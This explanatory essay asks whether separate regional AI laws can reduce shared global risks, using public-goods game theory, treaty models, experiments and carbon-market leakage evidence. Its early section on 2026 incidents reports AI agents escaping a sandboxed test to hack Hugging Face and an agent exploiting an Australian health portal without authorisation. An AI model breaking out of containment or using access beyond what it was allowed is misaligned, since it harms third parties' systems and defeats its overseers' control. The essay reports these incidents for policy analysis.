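# Whether uncoordinated regional AI initiatives can be effective against globally shared risks

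## What is a regional AI initiative, and which risks are shared?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly one jurisdiction at a time. Legislators in Sacramento, Brussels or Beijing write rules for the companies they can reach, on their own timetable, but some of the dangers they have in mind could start in one country and cause harm in another. Economists and diplomats have debated for decades, mostly about climate change, whether separate efforts like these can make the whole world safer. The debate about AI is newer, and a few terms need to be defined first.

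A regional initiative is a law, policy or institution that one state, province or bloc adopts. It is uncoordinated if no agreement requires it to match or depend on what other governments do. For example, two neighbouring towns that both ban fireworks are uncoordinated if either could drop its ban without breaking a promise to the other.

A shared risk is one whose harm can reach countries that had no part in creating it and cannot shut it out. Reducing such a risk produces a global public good. Its benefits reach every country, no one can withhold them, and one country's use does not reduce what is left for others. The recipe for oral rehydration solution (sugar, salt and clean water, for people with severe diarrhoea) is an example, since anyone can use it and no one has less of it afterwards. Public goods encourage free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide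 it.

### Local harms and shared ones

Many AI harms are not shared in this sense. Suppose an employer in Lyon screens job applicants with software that marks down women. The employer and the people harmed are both in France, so French authorities can inspect the tool, fine the company or ban the product. Whether Canada does the same makes almost no difference to the applicants. Even if the vendor sells the tool in forty countries, each can deal with it alone.

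Other risks cross regional borders. One is misuse, such as when someone uses a model trained abroad to attack a hospital network or get help with a biological weapon. Banning the model in the victim's country doesn't stop an attacker who lives elsewhere. Another is accidents with autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent with internet access can reach a server on another continent as easily as one nearby.

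Loss of control is related to these accidents but more extreme. It means that the people running an advanced system can no longer correct it or shut it down, and in the worst scenarios everyone is exposed, wherever the system began. Pressure to cut corners in a race is also a shared risk, mainly because it makes the other harms more likely. A company or government that fears falling behind has a reason to spend less time testing, and the extra risk falls partly on people who were never in the race.

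Countries can shut out risks to varying degrees. Better-defended computers, for instance, would keep out some foreign agents. But the defences have to work everywhere an agent might turn up, and the defender may not know when one has got in.

### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents caused real accidents in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). The environment was supposed to have no internet access. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the agents found a way online and attacked Hugging Face because they had concluded that it held the solution to their test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, interpreted the motive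 slightly differently in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), writing that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had accessed three other organisations' systems without authorisation.

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the July attack is much less informative about cross-border risk than an earlier incident that became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the earlier incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

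Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved on to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page. With no account or password, it read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the Australians that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the incident "relatively minor", which seems a fair description of the damage.

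The delays are harder to excuse. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email sent at 2.42 am to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he complained about the company's delay and said that investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach.

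OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The article puts the number of organisations that OpenAI had notified worldwide at more than 100. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

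### What Australia could do about it

Australia could do quite a lot on its own territory. Officials could take the server down, look for other security holes and bring in the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency. The prime minister could complain to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and parliament could question Kwon, who flew in from the United States for the hearing. But Australia had no say over the internal test in San Francisco where the problem began, and OpenAI held the records that would show what the agents had done. By the time of the hearing, the company was working through around 50 petabytes of those records, using about 7,000 dedicated chips. OpenAI also did not have to tell anyone what had happened. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged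 to parliament that the decision to notify was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law that changed this.

In September the Australian government said a taskforce would consider whether OpenAI had committed a criminal offence and whether to refer the matter to police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia already prohibits computer intrusion, but such offences assume a human hacker. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed for Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explained that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company that deployed it had the required state of mind, even though the company may have neither directed nor foreseen the act.

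By November the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' press article *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on this.

The government's response is a regional initiative that is still being developed. In September the prime minister's department, PM&C, set up a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover AI companies' duties to report incidents and whether existing offences and penalties are adequate. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. He promised a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent this kind of harm. None of this is binding yet. EconoTimes' *Australia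 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that officials need only consider a reporting requirement, and that the recommendations set no rule or start date for one.

OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the break-in. It had known for about 29 of those days, and a strict reporting duty, had one been in force in June, could have removed most of that delay. For the other 54 days, OpenAI says it didn't know about the break-in. A reporting law would shorten that period only if it pushed companies to watch their agents more closely while they are running.

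### Who is acting

Australia is joining the European Union, China and several American states, which already have their own AI laws. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) gives a running total of AI-related laws enacted in G20 countries, using figures from Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital legislation. Few people expect these laws to merge into one system soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* treats 2025 as the year the debate moved from the ideal of coherence between countries to the reality of separate regimes. Governments also withdraw AI policies, as the American federal government did that year when it rescinded its own earlier AI directives, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

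Washington's most recent step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, with an overseer whom Trump would name. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its reach is still better than that of any law Australia could pass, because the signatories include the companies whose agents caused the incidents above. Australians benefit without having done anything if the companies keep to the accord and the controls are good, but neither Australians nor the American government have any remedy under it if the companies don't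 comply.

### How to tell whether an initiative works

The test is the change in total risk to the world, compared with what would have happened without the initiative. Write R₀ for the expected harm across all countries if the region does nothing, and R₁ for the expected harm if it acts. The initiative is effective if R₁ is smaller than R₀, and the difference measures how effective it is. That difference has three parts:

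R₀ − R₁ = D − L + S

D is the reduction in the risk that comes from the region itself. L is any increase the policy causes elsewhere, for example because developers move abroad or foreign rivals speed up. S is any reduction it causes elsewhere, for example because companies apply the new rule in every market. The ratio of L to D is the leakage.

For example, suppose the world's risk is 100 units and companies in one region account for 30 of them. A new law cuts that to 20, removing a third of the region's contribution. If rivals abroad add 4 units in response, the world's total falls only to 94, and leakage is 40%. If they add 12, the total rises to 102, and the law has done harm even though every company in the region complies. If they add 4 but foreign companies also adopt the rule and remove another 10, the total drops to 84, below the 90 that the domestic figures alone would suggest.

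The Medicare breach shows leakage on a small scale. The agent failed at one Australian health body and went on to the next, so the first body's stronger security protected only itself. An Australian law could also shift the risk elsewhere. OpenAI might comply by keeping its agents off Australian government sites, which would make Australia safer but leave the other organisations on the company's notification list no safer than before. It might instead monitor every agent run in real time, which would benefit all of them even though only one country had passed the law.

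Counting laws can't distinguish these cases. Our World in Data warns that its total does not measure the laws' importance, since one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. The count also comes from searching for terms such as "artificial intelligence", so it could presumably include a law that subsidised AI development as readily as one that restrained it.

Counting compliant companies is a better measure but still an incomplete one, because it leaves out everyone the law doesn't cover and ignores what the companies would have done anyway. OpenAI began reviewing past agent activity after the attacks in July, when Australia had no reporting law. If such a law arrives in 2027 and OpenAI passes its first inspection with an excellent monitoring system, that will be partly because of the previous year's attacks.

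Nobody can observe R₀, and for rare catastrophes nobody can observe R₁ either, since many years can pass without a catastrophe even when the risk is high. The evidence has to be indirect, such as whether a company dropped a practice it would otherwise have kept, whether the change covered all its users or only those in one market, and whether someone else picked up the activity. Judgments about real policies will therefore be much less exact than the arithmetic.

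### The case for "no"

*International Governance*, a section of the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that individual countries cannot effectively regulate AI just within their own borders. The section, which seems to date from about 2024, gives three reasons. First, no country has a monopoly on AI development, so if the United States imposed strict rules, developers in countries with laxer rules could still build and release dangerous systems. Second, the risks are global in their effects. James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended China's invitation to the 2023 Bletchley summit on the grounds that Britain could not protect its public while excluding a leading AI nation. Third, without coordination, governments may hesitate to regulate strictly for fear of falling behind, which lowers standards everywhere.

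The parts of this claim are not equally strong. The lack of a monopoly shows that no single country can eliminate the risk, but not that none can reduce it. Much depends on which country acts. American companies built the agents in every incident described here, so an American rule could have covered all of them at the source. The global reach of the harm explains why Australians were exposed, but it also means that a model made safer where it is built is safer for everyone it might have reached.

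The fear of falling behind concerns whether governments will be willing to act, and only indirectly what their laws would achieve. Australia's willingness to go ahead is weak evidence against it, because the country has no frontier developer to hold back. CeSIA also qualifies the "no" by describing national measures with effects far outside the jurisdictions that adopted them, including the EU's AI Act and American controls on chip exports.

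## Do countries acting separately supply enough of a good that everyone shares?

CeSIA's third argument was about governments that fear falling behind in a race. Economists have an older concern that applies even when nobody is racing. A country that pays to reduce a shared risk bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it may decide not to act, no matter how much other countries would benefit.

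### The public goods game

Economists usually explain the problem with the linear public goods game. Each of N countries decides whether to contribute to a shared good. A country that contributes gives up 1 unit, and every country gains b units from that contribution, including those that contribute nothing. The difficult case is b < 1 < bN, where a contributor gives up more than it gets back but less than the whole group gains.

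Suppose ten countries can each contribute 1 to a shared good, and each contribution gives every country a benefit, b, of 0.3. If all ten contribute, each receives 3 and pays 1, for a net gain of 2. If one government keeps its money while the other nine contribute, it gets 2.7. If none of the others contributes, it gets −0.7 by contributing and 0 by doing nothing. Contributing leaves it 0.7 worse off whatever the others do, so ten self-interested governments all pay nothing and get nothing, although each could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

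A country acting alone can still be effective. In the game, a lone contributor spends 1 and produces benefits worth 3, mostly for other countries. If the good is a reduction in risk, the world's total risk falls even though the contributing government ends up worse off. That loss explains why governments would rarely volunteer, which is a separate problem from whether the initiative works.

This game assumes that every contribution is worth the same, so nobody responds to a contribution by doing less, and leakage is zero. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (2000) describes a different case, in which each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last. When one country cuts its emissions, an additional tonne does less damage, so other countries have less reason to cut theirs. One country's effort can also make action cheaper for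 the rest, in which case they will do more.

### A country large enough to pay alone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson identified an exception, the "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains enough from the shared good to provide it even if that member has to bear the whole cost.

The ten countries above were identical, so none of them could play this role. Suppose instead that each country benefits in proportion to the size of its economy, and that one country's economy is 40% of the total. Each contribution is still worth 3 to the world, but the large country gets 1.2 of that, which is more than the cost of 1. It therefore contributes regardless of what the others do, and the other nine countries share the remaining 1.8 without paying for it.

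But the large country will usually stop too early. Suppose the first contribution is worth 3 to the world, the second 2.4, the third 1.8, the fourth 1.2 and the fifth 0.6. Four contributions would be best for the world, since each of those is worth more than it costs. But the large country's share of the second contribution is only 0.96, which is less than the contribution costs, so it makes only one.

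### When contributions don't simply add up

So far, the total supply has been the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally assumed this for all public goods, but that many goods work differently. For some, the supply equals the smallest contribution. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, repeat his example of a circular island protected by a dyke, where everyone's safety depends on the lowest stretch. For others, the supply equals the largest contribution, as when several teams look for a cure and everyone benefits from the best team's discovery.

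Barrett applied the same distinction to global problems in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He calls the sum aggregate effort, the minimum weakest link and the maximum single best effort. Barrett's examples, as given in Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, are slowing climate change, eradicating polio and diverting an asteroid.

The supply type largely determines what one region can achieve alone. Suppose five countries contribute 1, 3, 4, 4 and 8 units, and one of them adds 2 more.

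| Who adds 2 units | Sum (was 20) | Minimum (was 1) | Maximum (was 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest contributor (1 to 3) | 22 | 3 | 8 |
| A middle contributor (4 to 6) | 22 | 1 | 8 |
| The highest contributor (8 to 10) | 22 | 1 | 10 |

With an aggregate-effort good, each region's effort counts only in proportion to its size. Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to make much difference to the climate. A large emitter can make a real difference, but it can't solve the problem alone.

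With a weakest-link good, only the lowest contributor can raise the overall level by itself. Every other country wastes its money by doing more at home, and would do better to help the lowest contributor. This gives rich countries a selfish reason to support health services in poor ones. Countries are also less tempted to free ride, because one that falls below the rest reduces its own protection too. However, all countries may settle at a low level, since none gains by going first.

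One capable country can supply a single-best-effort, or "best-shot", good for the whole world. The United States built the Global Positioning System, for example, and people everywhere navigate with it. But free riding is also most tempting with these goods, because a second country's contribution adds nothing. According to Anomaly, they still tend to be in short supply because leaders would rather let another country that can afford them pay. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this prediction.

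Arce and Sandler doubt that the pure extremes are common among real international problems. They describe softer versions in which the smallest or largest contribution counts most but others still count. One example is protection against computer viruses, where a careless user endangers the whole network but a careful one still helps. In one of their numerical cases, a first unit of effort by one of two countries gives each a benefit of 2. A second unit adds 2 if it comes from the other country but only 1 if it comes from the same one. A country that goes further alone therefore still benefits, but by half as much.

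### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Governments could escape the prisoners' dilemma by signing a treaty, but no world authority would enforce it. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it is in each member's interest to stay in and keep to the terms. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) works out how many members such a treaty can have.

In his model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whether to contribute, and each outsider chooses alone. The outsiders never contribute, for the reasons already given. The members contribute only if they gain as a group, which requires k × b to be greater than 1, where k is the number of members.

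In the earlier example of ten identical countries with b at 0.3, three treaty members would each contribute 1 and get back 0.9, so they wouldn't contribute. Four members would each get back 1.2, so they contribute and gain 0.2 each, while the six outsiders get 1.2 each without contributing. No member wants to leave, because the other three would then stop contributing and its gain would fall from 0.2 to 0. A fifth country won't join, because it would contribute 1 to receive an extra 0.3. The treaty therefore stays at four members and produces a total gain of 8, compared with 20 if all ten countries took part.

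The same reasoning gives the size of the treaty for other values of b:

| Benefit per contribution (b) | Members | Total gain if all ten contribute | Total gain under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

All ten countries join only when there is almost nothing to gain. Barrett's main conclusion, which he finds depressing, is that participation is broadest where a global agreement matters least. The last column shows that the two-member treaty at the bottom leaves four-fifths of the possible gain unclaimed but still achieves ten times as much as the universal treaty at the top.

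Barrett measures the gains from cooperating against what countries would do anyway, so the gains can be small even when the problem is large. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He argues that a ban was so valuable relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. This is close to Olson's privileged group and, strictly speaking, falls outside Barrett's model, which assumes that a country acting alone never gains more from contributing than it spends. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries that hadn't signed.

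Arce and Sandler found something similar in the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. Most signatories had already met the target or were well on their way when they adopted the protocol. On average, countries had made two-thirds of the required cut before negotiators drafted the treaty. Near-perfect compliance would therefore be poor evidence of how much the treaty reduced emissions.

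Barrett also considered whether countries could support a larger treaty by threatening to stop contributing if anyone cheats. With ten members, the threat is not believable. Suppose one country fails to contribute, and then has to make amends by contributing while the other nine withhold their contributions. During the punishment, each of the nine gets only 0.3, from the offender's contribution. If they forgave the offender and everyone contributed again, each would get 2. They would all prefer to forgive, and a country thinking of cheating knows this. In a group of four, the threat is believable because each of the other members gets 0.3 by punishing and only 0.2 by forgiving. With five members, forgiving yields 0.5, so the threat fails again.

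The main obstacle here is getting countries to join a treaty, rather than getting members to keep their promises. International law obliges countries to honour the treaties they join, but they are free not to join. Barrett's first calculation assumes that every member complies, and the treaty still attracts only four countries. In his 2000 article, he calls the record of compliance "exemplary" and concludes that deterring free riders is the hardest part of treaty design to get right.

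The result assumes that countries are identical, contribute fully or not at all, and can punish only by withholding the good. Trade sanctions, which the Montreal Protocol used, can support more cooperation. The most important assumption is that governments can always renegotiate. If they could commit to never forgiving a defector, a rule that either all contribute or none do could sustain cooperation among any number of countries. Barrett thinks real diplomats can't make that commitment, since nothing stops them from meeting again and agreeing on something better. I find it hard to imagine a government keeping a dangerous risk high just to punish a defector.

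### When a group has to reach a target

Countries might contribute more if the world has to reach some minimum level of effort to avoid a catastrophe, because any one country's contribution could then be decisive. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested this with real money in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common account. If the account reached €120, everyone in the group kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

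Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, and the other five came close. Only one of ten succeeded at 50%, and none did at 10%. Failing at 10% made financial sense, because a student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20, whereas members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each. At 90%, members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, so the five groups that failed could have expected to keep more by coordinating better.

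These students knew the exact target, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, examined what happens when players don't. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

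In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips, and each member lost €15 if the group fell short. In the second version, the size of the loss was uncertain, from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold was uncertain, from 100 to 200 chips, and in the fourth, both were uncertain. Ten groups played each version.

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. In each of the two groups that failed, one player contributed far less than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. The groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, averaging about 167 chips, but then bought fewer than 80.

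The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and every other player has bought 15 chips, a player who buys 14 saves €1 but loses more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs €1 and returns €0.20 to its buyer but is worth €2 to the group, so players face the same kind of incentives as in a public goods game.

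Uncertainty about a threshold does less harm when it is smaller. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated the level of uncertainty below which groups should succeed, and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and adds that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. But extra effort that stops short of a threshold may not prevent the catastrophe. The groups that bought 77 chips on average bought more than the zero that theory predicted, but most of them had not reduced their risk of disaster at all.

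### Many small institutions or one large one

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, used a computer model and reached a more hopeful conclusion about local action. The model has a population of 100, whose members meet in groups of four. Some contribute a tenth of their wealth to avoiding a disaster, and some contribute nothing. Punishers contribute and also pay a small tax towards an institution that fines those who don't. If a group has fewer than three contributors, its members lose everything they have left, with a probability that the researchers vary. Over time, individuals tend to copy others who are doing better, and occasionally they try something at random.

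The study compared two kinds of institution that fine people who don't cooperate. A global institution starts issuing fines once 25 of the 100 individuals pay for it, and then covers everybody. A local institution needs only one individual in a group of four to pay for it, and covers that group. When the risk of disaster was 20%, an average of 56.6% of groups met their target with local institutions, compared with 0.05% with the global one. At a risk of 50%, the difference almost disappeared (97.6% and 95.3%) because most groups cooperated anyway.

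Once the global institution has enough money to fine people, free riders disappear and the tax seems wasteful. Contributors who don't pay the tax do slightly better than the punishers, so others copy them until funding falls below the minimum and free riding returns. Local institutions don't depend on a minimum for the whole population. Even when punishers are fairly rare, some groups contain one, and fines work there. The population tends to settle into a mix of contributors and punishers, with enough punishers to keep free riders from taking over.

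Vasconcelos and colleagues present this as support for tackling climate change through many institutions instead of one, but the model supports a narrower claim. Each group of four has its own target and suffers its own disaster, so a group that succeeds is safe even if every other group fails. The groups are more like 25 villages with separate wells than 25 villages sharing one atmosphere. The local institutions are also a form of coordination, because they bind several members who could otherwise free ride on one another. This makes the model better evidence for small agreements than for a single country acting alone. Later work by some of the same researchers adds features such as coalitions (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019, *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods*) and elections (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025, *A new electoral bottom-up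 model of institutional governance*).

### From students to states

Of the 20 related experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg list, 19 used students. Their own players were anonymous, had equal resources and played for a few euros in a single session. Governments know whom they are dealing with, meet repeatedly and can trade a concession on one issue for help on another, all of which should make cooperation easier. But they also answer to voters and companies that bear the costs, and the leaders who act may be out of office before anyone benefits. It isn't clear which differences matter more.

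Equal players are a particular problem because they rule out Olson's exception. In a group of ten identical students, no one can represent a country with 40% of the world's economy. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came a little closer to real negotiations by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, but three students are still very different from a cabinet.

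For these reasons the success rates shouldn't be read as forecasts, especially the simulation's 56.6%, which depends on the chosen fines, taxes and group sizes. Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy. Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned similar people to games that differed in one respect, and cooperation collapsed when the threshold became uncertain. Governments facing the same incentives could well behave similarly, though perhaps less dramatically. Communication might help them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better outcomes when players could share how they felt about the game and its prospects, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication made no difference to the committed free riders, however.

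Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, in which countries endorsed limiting warming to 2 °C but then pledged cuts too small to meet that limit. The Accord fits the pattern, but cutting emissions was also expensive, and we can't tell from a single negotiation how much of the shortfall came from uncertainty about the threshold and how much from the cost.

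## What has region-by-region climate policy achieved?

Three decades of climate talks, including those in Copenhagen, never produced a binding global deal. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legal limits on emissions, but only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when its emissions were far above its limit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each one writes its own pledge and has no legal duty to meet it.

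Governments have mostly decided for themselves how much to cut emissions. Many chose emissions trading, in which a government caps the total emissions of certain plants and issues a tradable allowance for each tonne under the cap. A plant has to buy more allowances if it emits more than its own permit, and can sell any it doesn't need. The EU opened its market in 2005. Thirty-eight such systems covered about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, according to *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026).

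Regions began pricing carbon at different times and at different prices, and some never did, so economists have many cases to compare. Climate policy provides more evidence on how one region's effort affects the world total than policy on any other shared risk.

### Cuts at home

Emissions from the power stations and factories in the EU carbon market have roughly halved since 2005, according to Bruegel's *The EU emissions trading system works* (2026). Most of the fall came from electricity. CER's *A stronger carbon market is necessary for a more competitive European industry* (2026) describes a shift from coal to gas and a large expansion of renewable energy, with slower progress in industry. Some of this would have happened without the market, because the 2008 financial crisis reduced output and governments separately subsidised wind and solar power. To measure the market's effect, researchers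 have to estimate what the same plants would have emitted without it.

In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) compared changes in emissions at French manufacturers regulated by the EU carbon market with changes at similar unregulated firms. The market cut the regulated firms' emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. Firms made these cuts mainly by investing in cleaner equipment. The reductions caused by the market accounted for between 28% and 47% of the fall in French industrial emissions over the period. Colmer and colleagues note that studies of other countries found reductions in Norway but not in Germany or Lithuania.

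The broadest recent review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024), covers carbon taxes as well as trading systems. It combines 80 studies of 21 schemes, each comparing emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of emissions without one. On average, introducing a carbon price cut the emissions it covered by 10.4%. Seventeen of the schemes had statistically significant reductions, ranging from 5% to 21%.

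Researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, which could inflate that average. When the reviewers kept only the results with enough statistical power to detect an effect reliably (about 30% of them), the average fell to 6.8%. They also judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, often because of a poorly chosen comparison group, but dropping those studies barely changed the average.

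The review's estimate for the EU market is a 7.3% cut in emissions. The market covers about 5% of world emissions, according to Colmer and colleagues, so a cut of that size removed a little under 0.4% of the world total. Allowances were cheap in the years studied, at about $20 a tonne on average. The results predate the recent rise in prices, according to *Carbon pricing works*, a press release from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute behind the review. The effect could be larger now, but differences in price did not explain why some schemes in the review achieved more than others.

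### Where the emissions go

All of these figures are for emissions inside the region, so they leave out any leakage.

One cause of leakage is that industry relocates. If cement made in Spain carries a carbon price and cement made in Morocco doesn't, Spanish builders may import more, and a Spanish firm may put its next kiln in Morocco. Fuel markets can also cause leakage. When a region burns less coal and gas, the world price of both falls, and buyers elsewhere burn more. Leakage can be negative too, for example when firms outside the region adopt cleaner methods that the carbon price encouraged inside it.

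If a region cuts its emissions by 100 units and leakage is 14%, emissions elsewhere rise by 14 units and the world total falls by 86. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) reports this 14% average, calculated from 310 estimates in 25 modelling studies. Most estimates were between 5% and 25%, which would leave a net cut of 75 to 95 units. In scenarios where the region also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, average leakage was 6%.

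The leakage estimates in Chen and colleagues' newer review vary much more, from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. Part of the spread comes from the type of model. Models of the whole economy gave estimates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower ones, many of which covered only the energy sector or a single heavy industry. Estimates were also lower for larger groups, falling by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions that a policy covered. In one model that the review cites, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort.

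### Less leakage than the models predicted

Researchers who looked for leakage in trade records after the EU market opened have mostly found little. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of it. Colmer and colleagues found that French firms had not started importing more of their inputs, or more carbon-heavy ones. But Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade flows, carbon leakage and the EU emissions trading system*, used newer data and found some leakage through imports. When Chen and colleagues pooled the three most reliable trade studies, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

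Free allowances are probably a large part of the explanation. If an allowance costs €70, a steelworks that emits 100 tonnes pays €7,000 when it has to buy all its allowances. If the government gives it 90, it pays only €700 and has little reason to move, but it still saves €70 for each tonne it cuts. The EU has given free allowances to its heavy industry from the beginning. They still covered nearly half of the emissions from power stations and factories in the market in 2024, according to the European Commission. Most models that predict high leakage are based on stricter policies.

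Broader data do show leakage. In *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) used satellite data on cement and steel plants in 140 countries. They estimated that each extra dollar per tonne in the carbon price cut a plant's emissions by 1.3%, and that trade offset 13% of these cuts. The working paper behind their article, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, calls the 13% figure a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu's *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which covers 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, also found that stricter policy in one country raised the emissions embodied in its imports.

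Trade records also can't capture the effect on fuel prices. Colmer and colleagues conclude that the EU market reduced global emissions, and the lack of outsourcing is good evidence for that. But when French factories burn less gas, the price falls and buyers elsewhere can burn more, which wouldn't appear in any French company's accounts. Higher emissions elsewhere therefore likely offset some of the EU's cuts, even if the trade studies are right.

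Some schemes leaked more. China's regional pilot markets charged only about $5 a tonne, yet within three or four years firms were shifting investment to places without a carbon price. When states in the northeastern United States priced carbon from their power stations, they imported more electricity from neighbouring states, mostly from gas plants. Chen and colleagues' review includes one model estimate of 45% leakage from California's carbon market. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, companies cut emissions even at sites that the rules didn't cover. The carbon price explains little of this variation. How easily the activity can move seems to matter more, since importing electricity from a neighbouring state is much easier than moving a cement works overseas.

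### Cheaper solar panels

Chen and colleagues' review includes no after-the-fact evidence on the spread of clean technology to places without a carbon price, partly because that spread can take many years. The history of solar power suggests that this is a serious omission.

In 2000, Germany guaranteed a fixed price for 20 years to anyone who fed solar power into the grid. The price was far above the market rate, and electricity customers paid for it through their bills. Without the guarantee, few people would have bought panels. German demand gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger factories and improve their designs. Many of these factories were in China, where the state gave them cheap land and credit. China introduced a national guaranteed price in 2011 and soon became the largest market as well as the largest producer.

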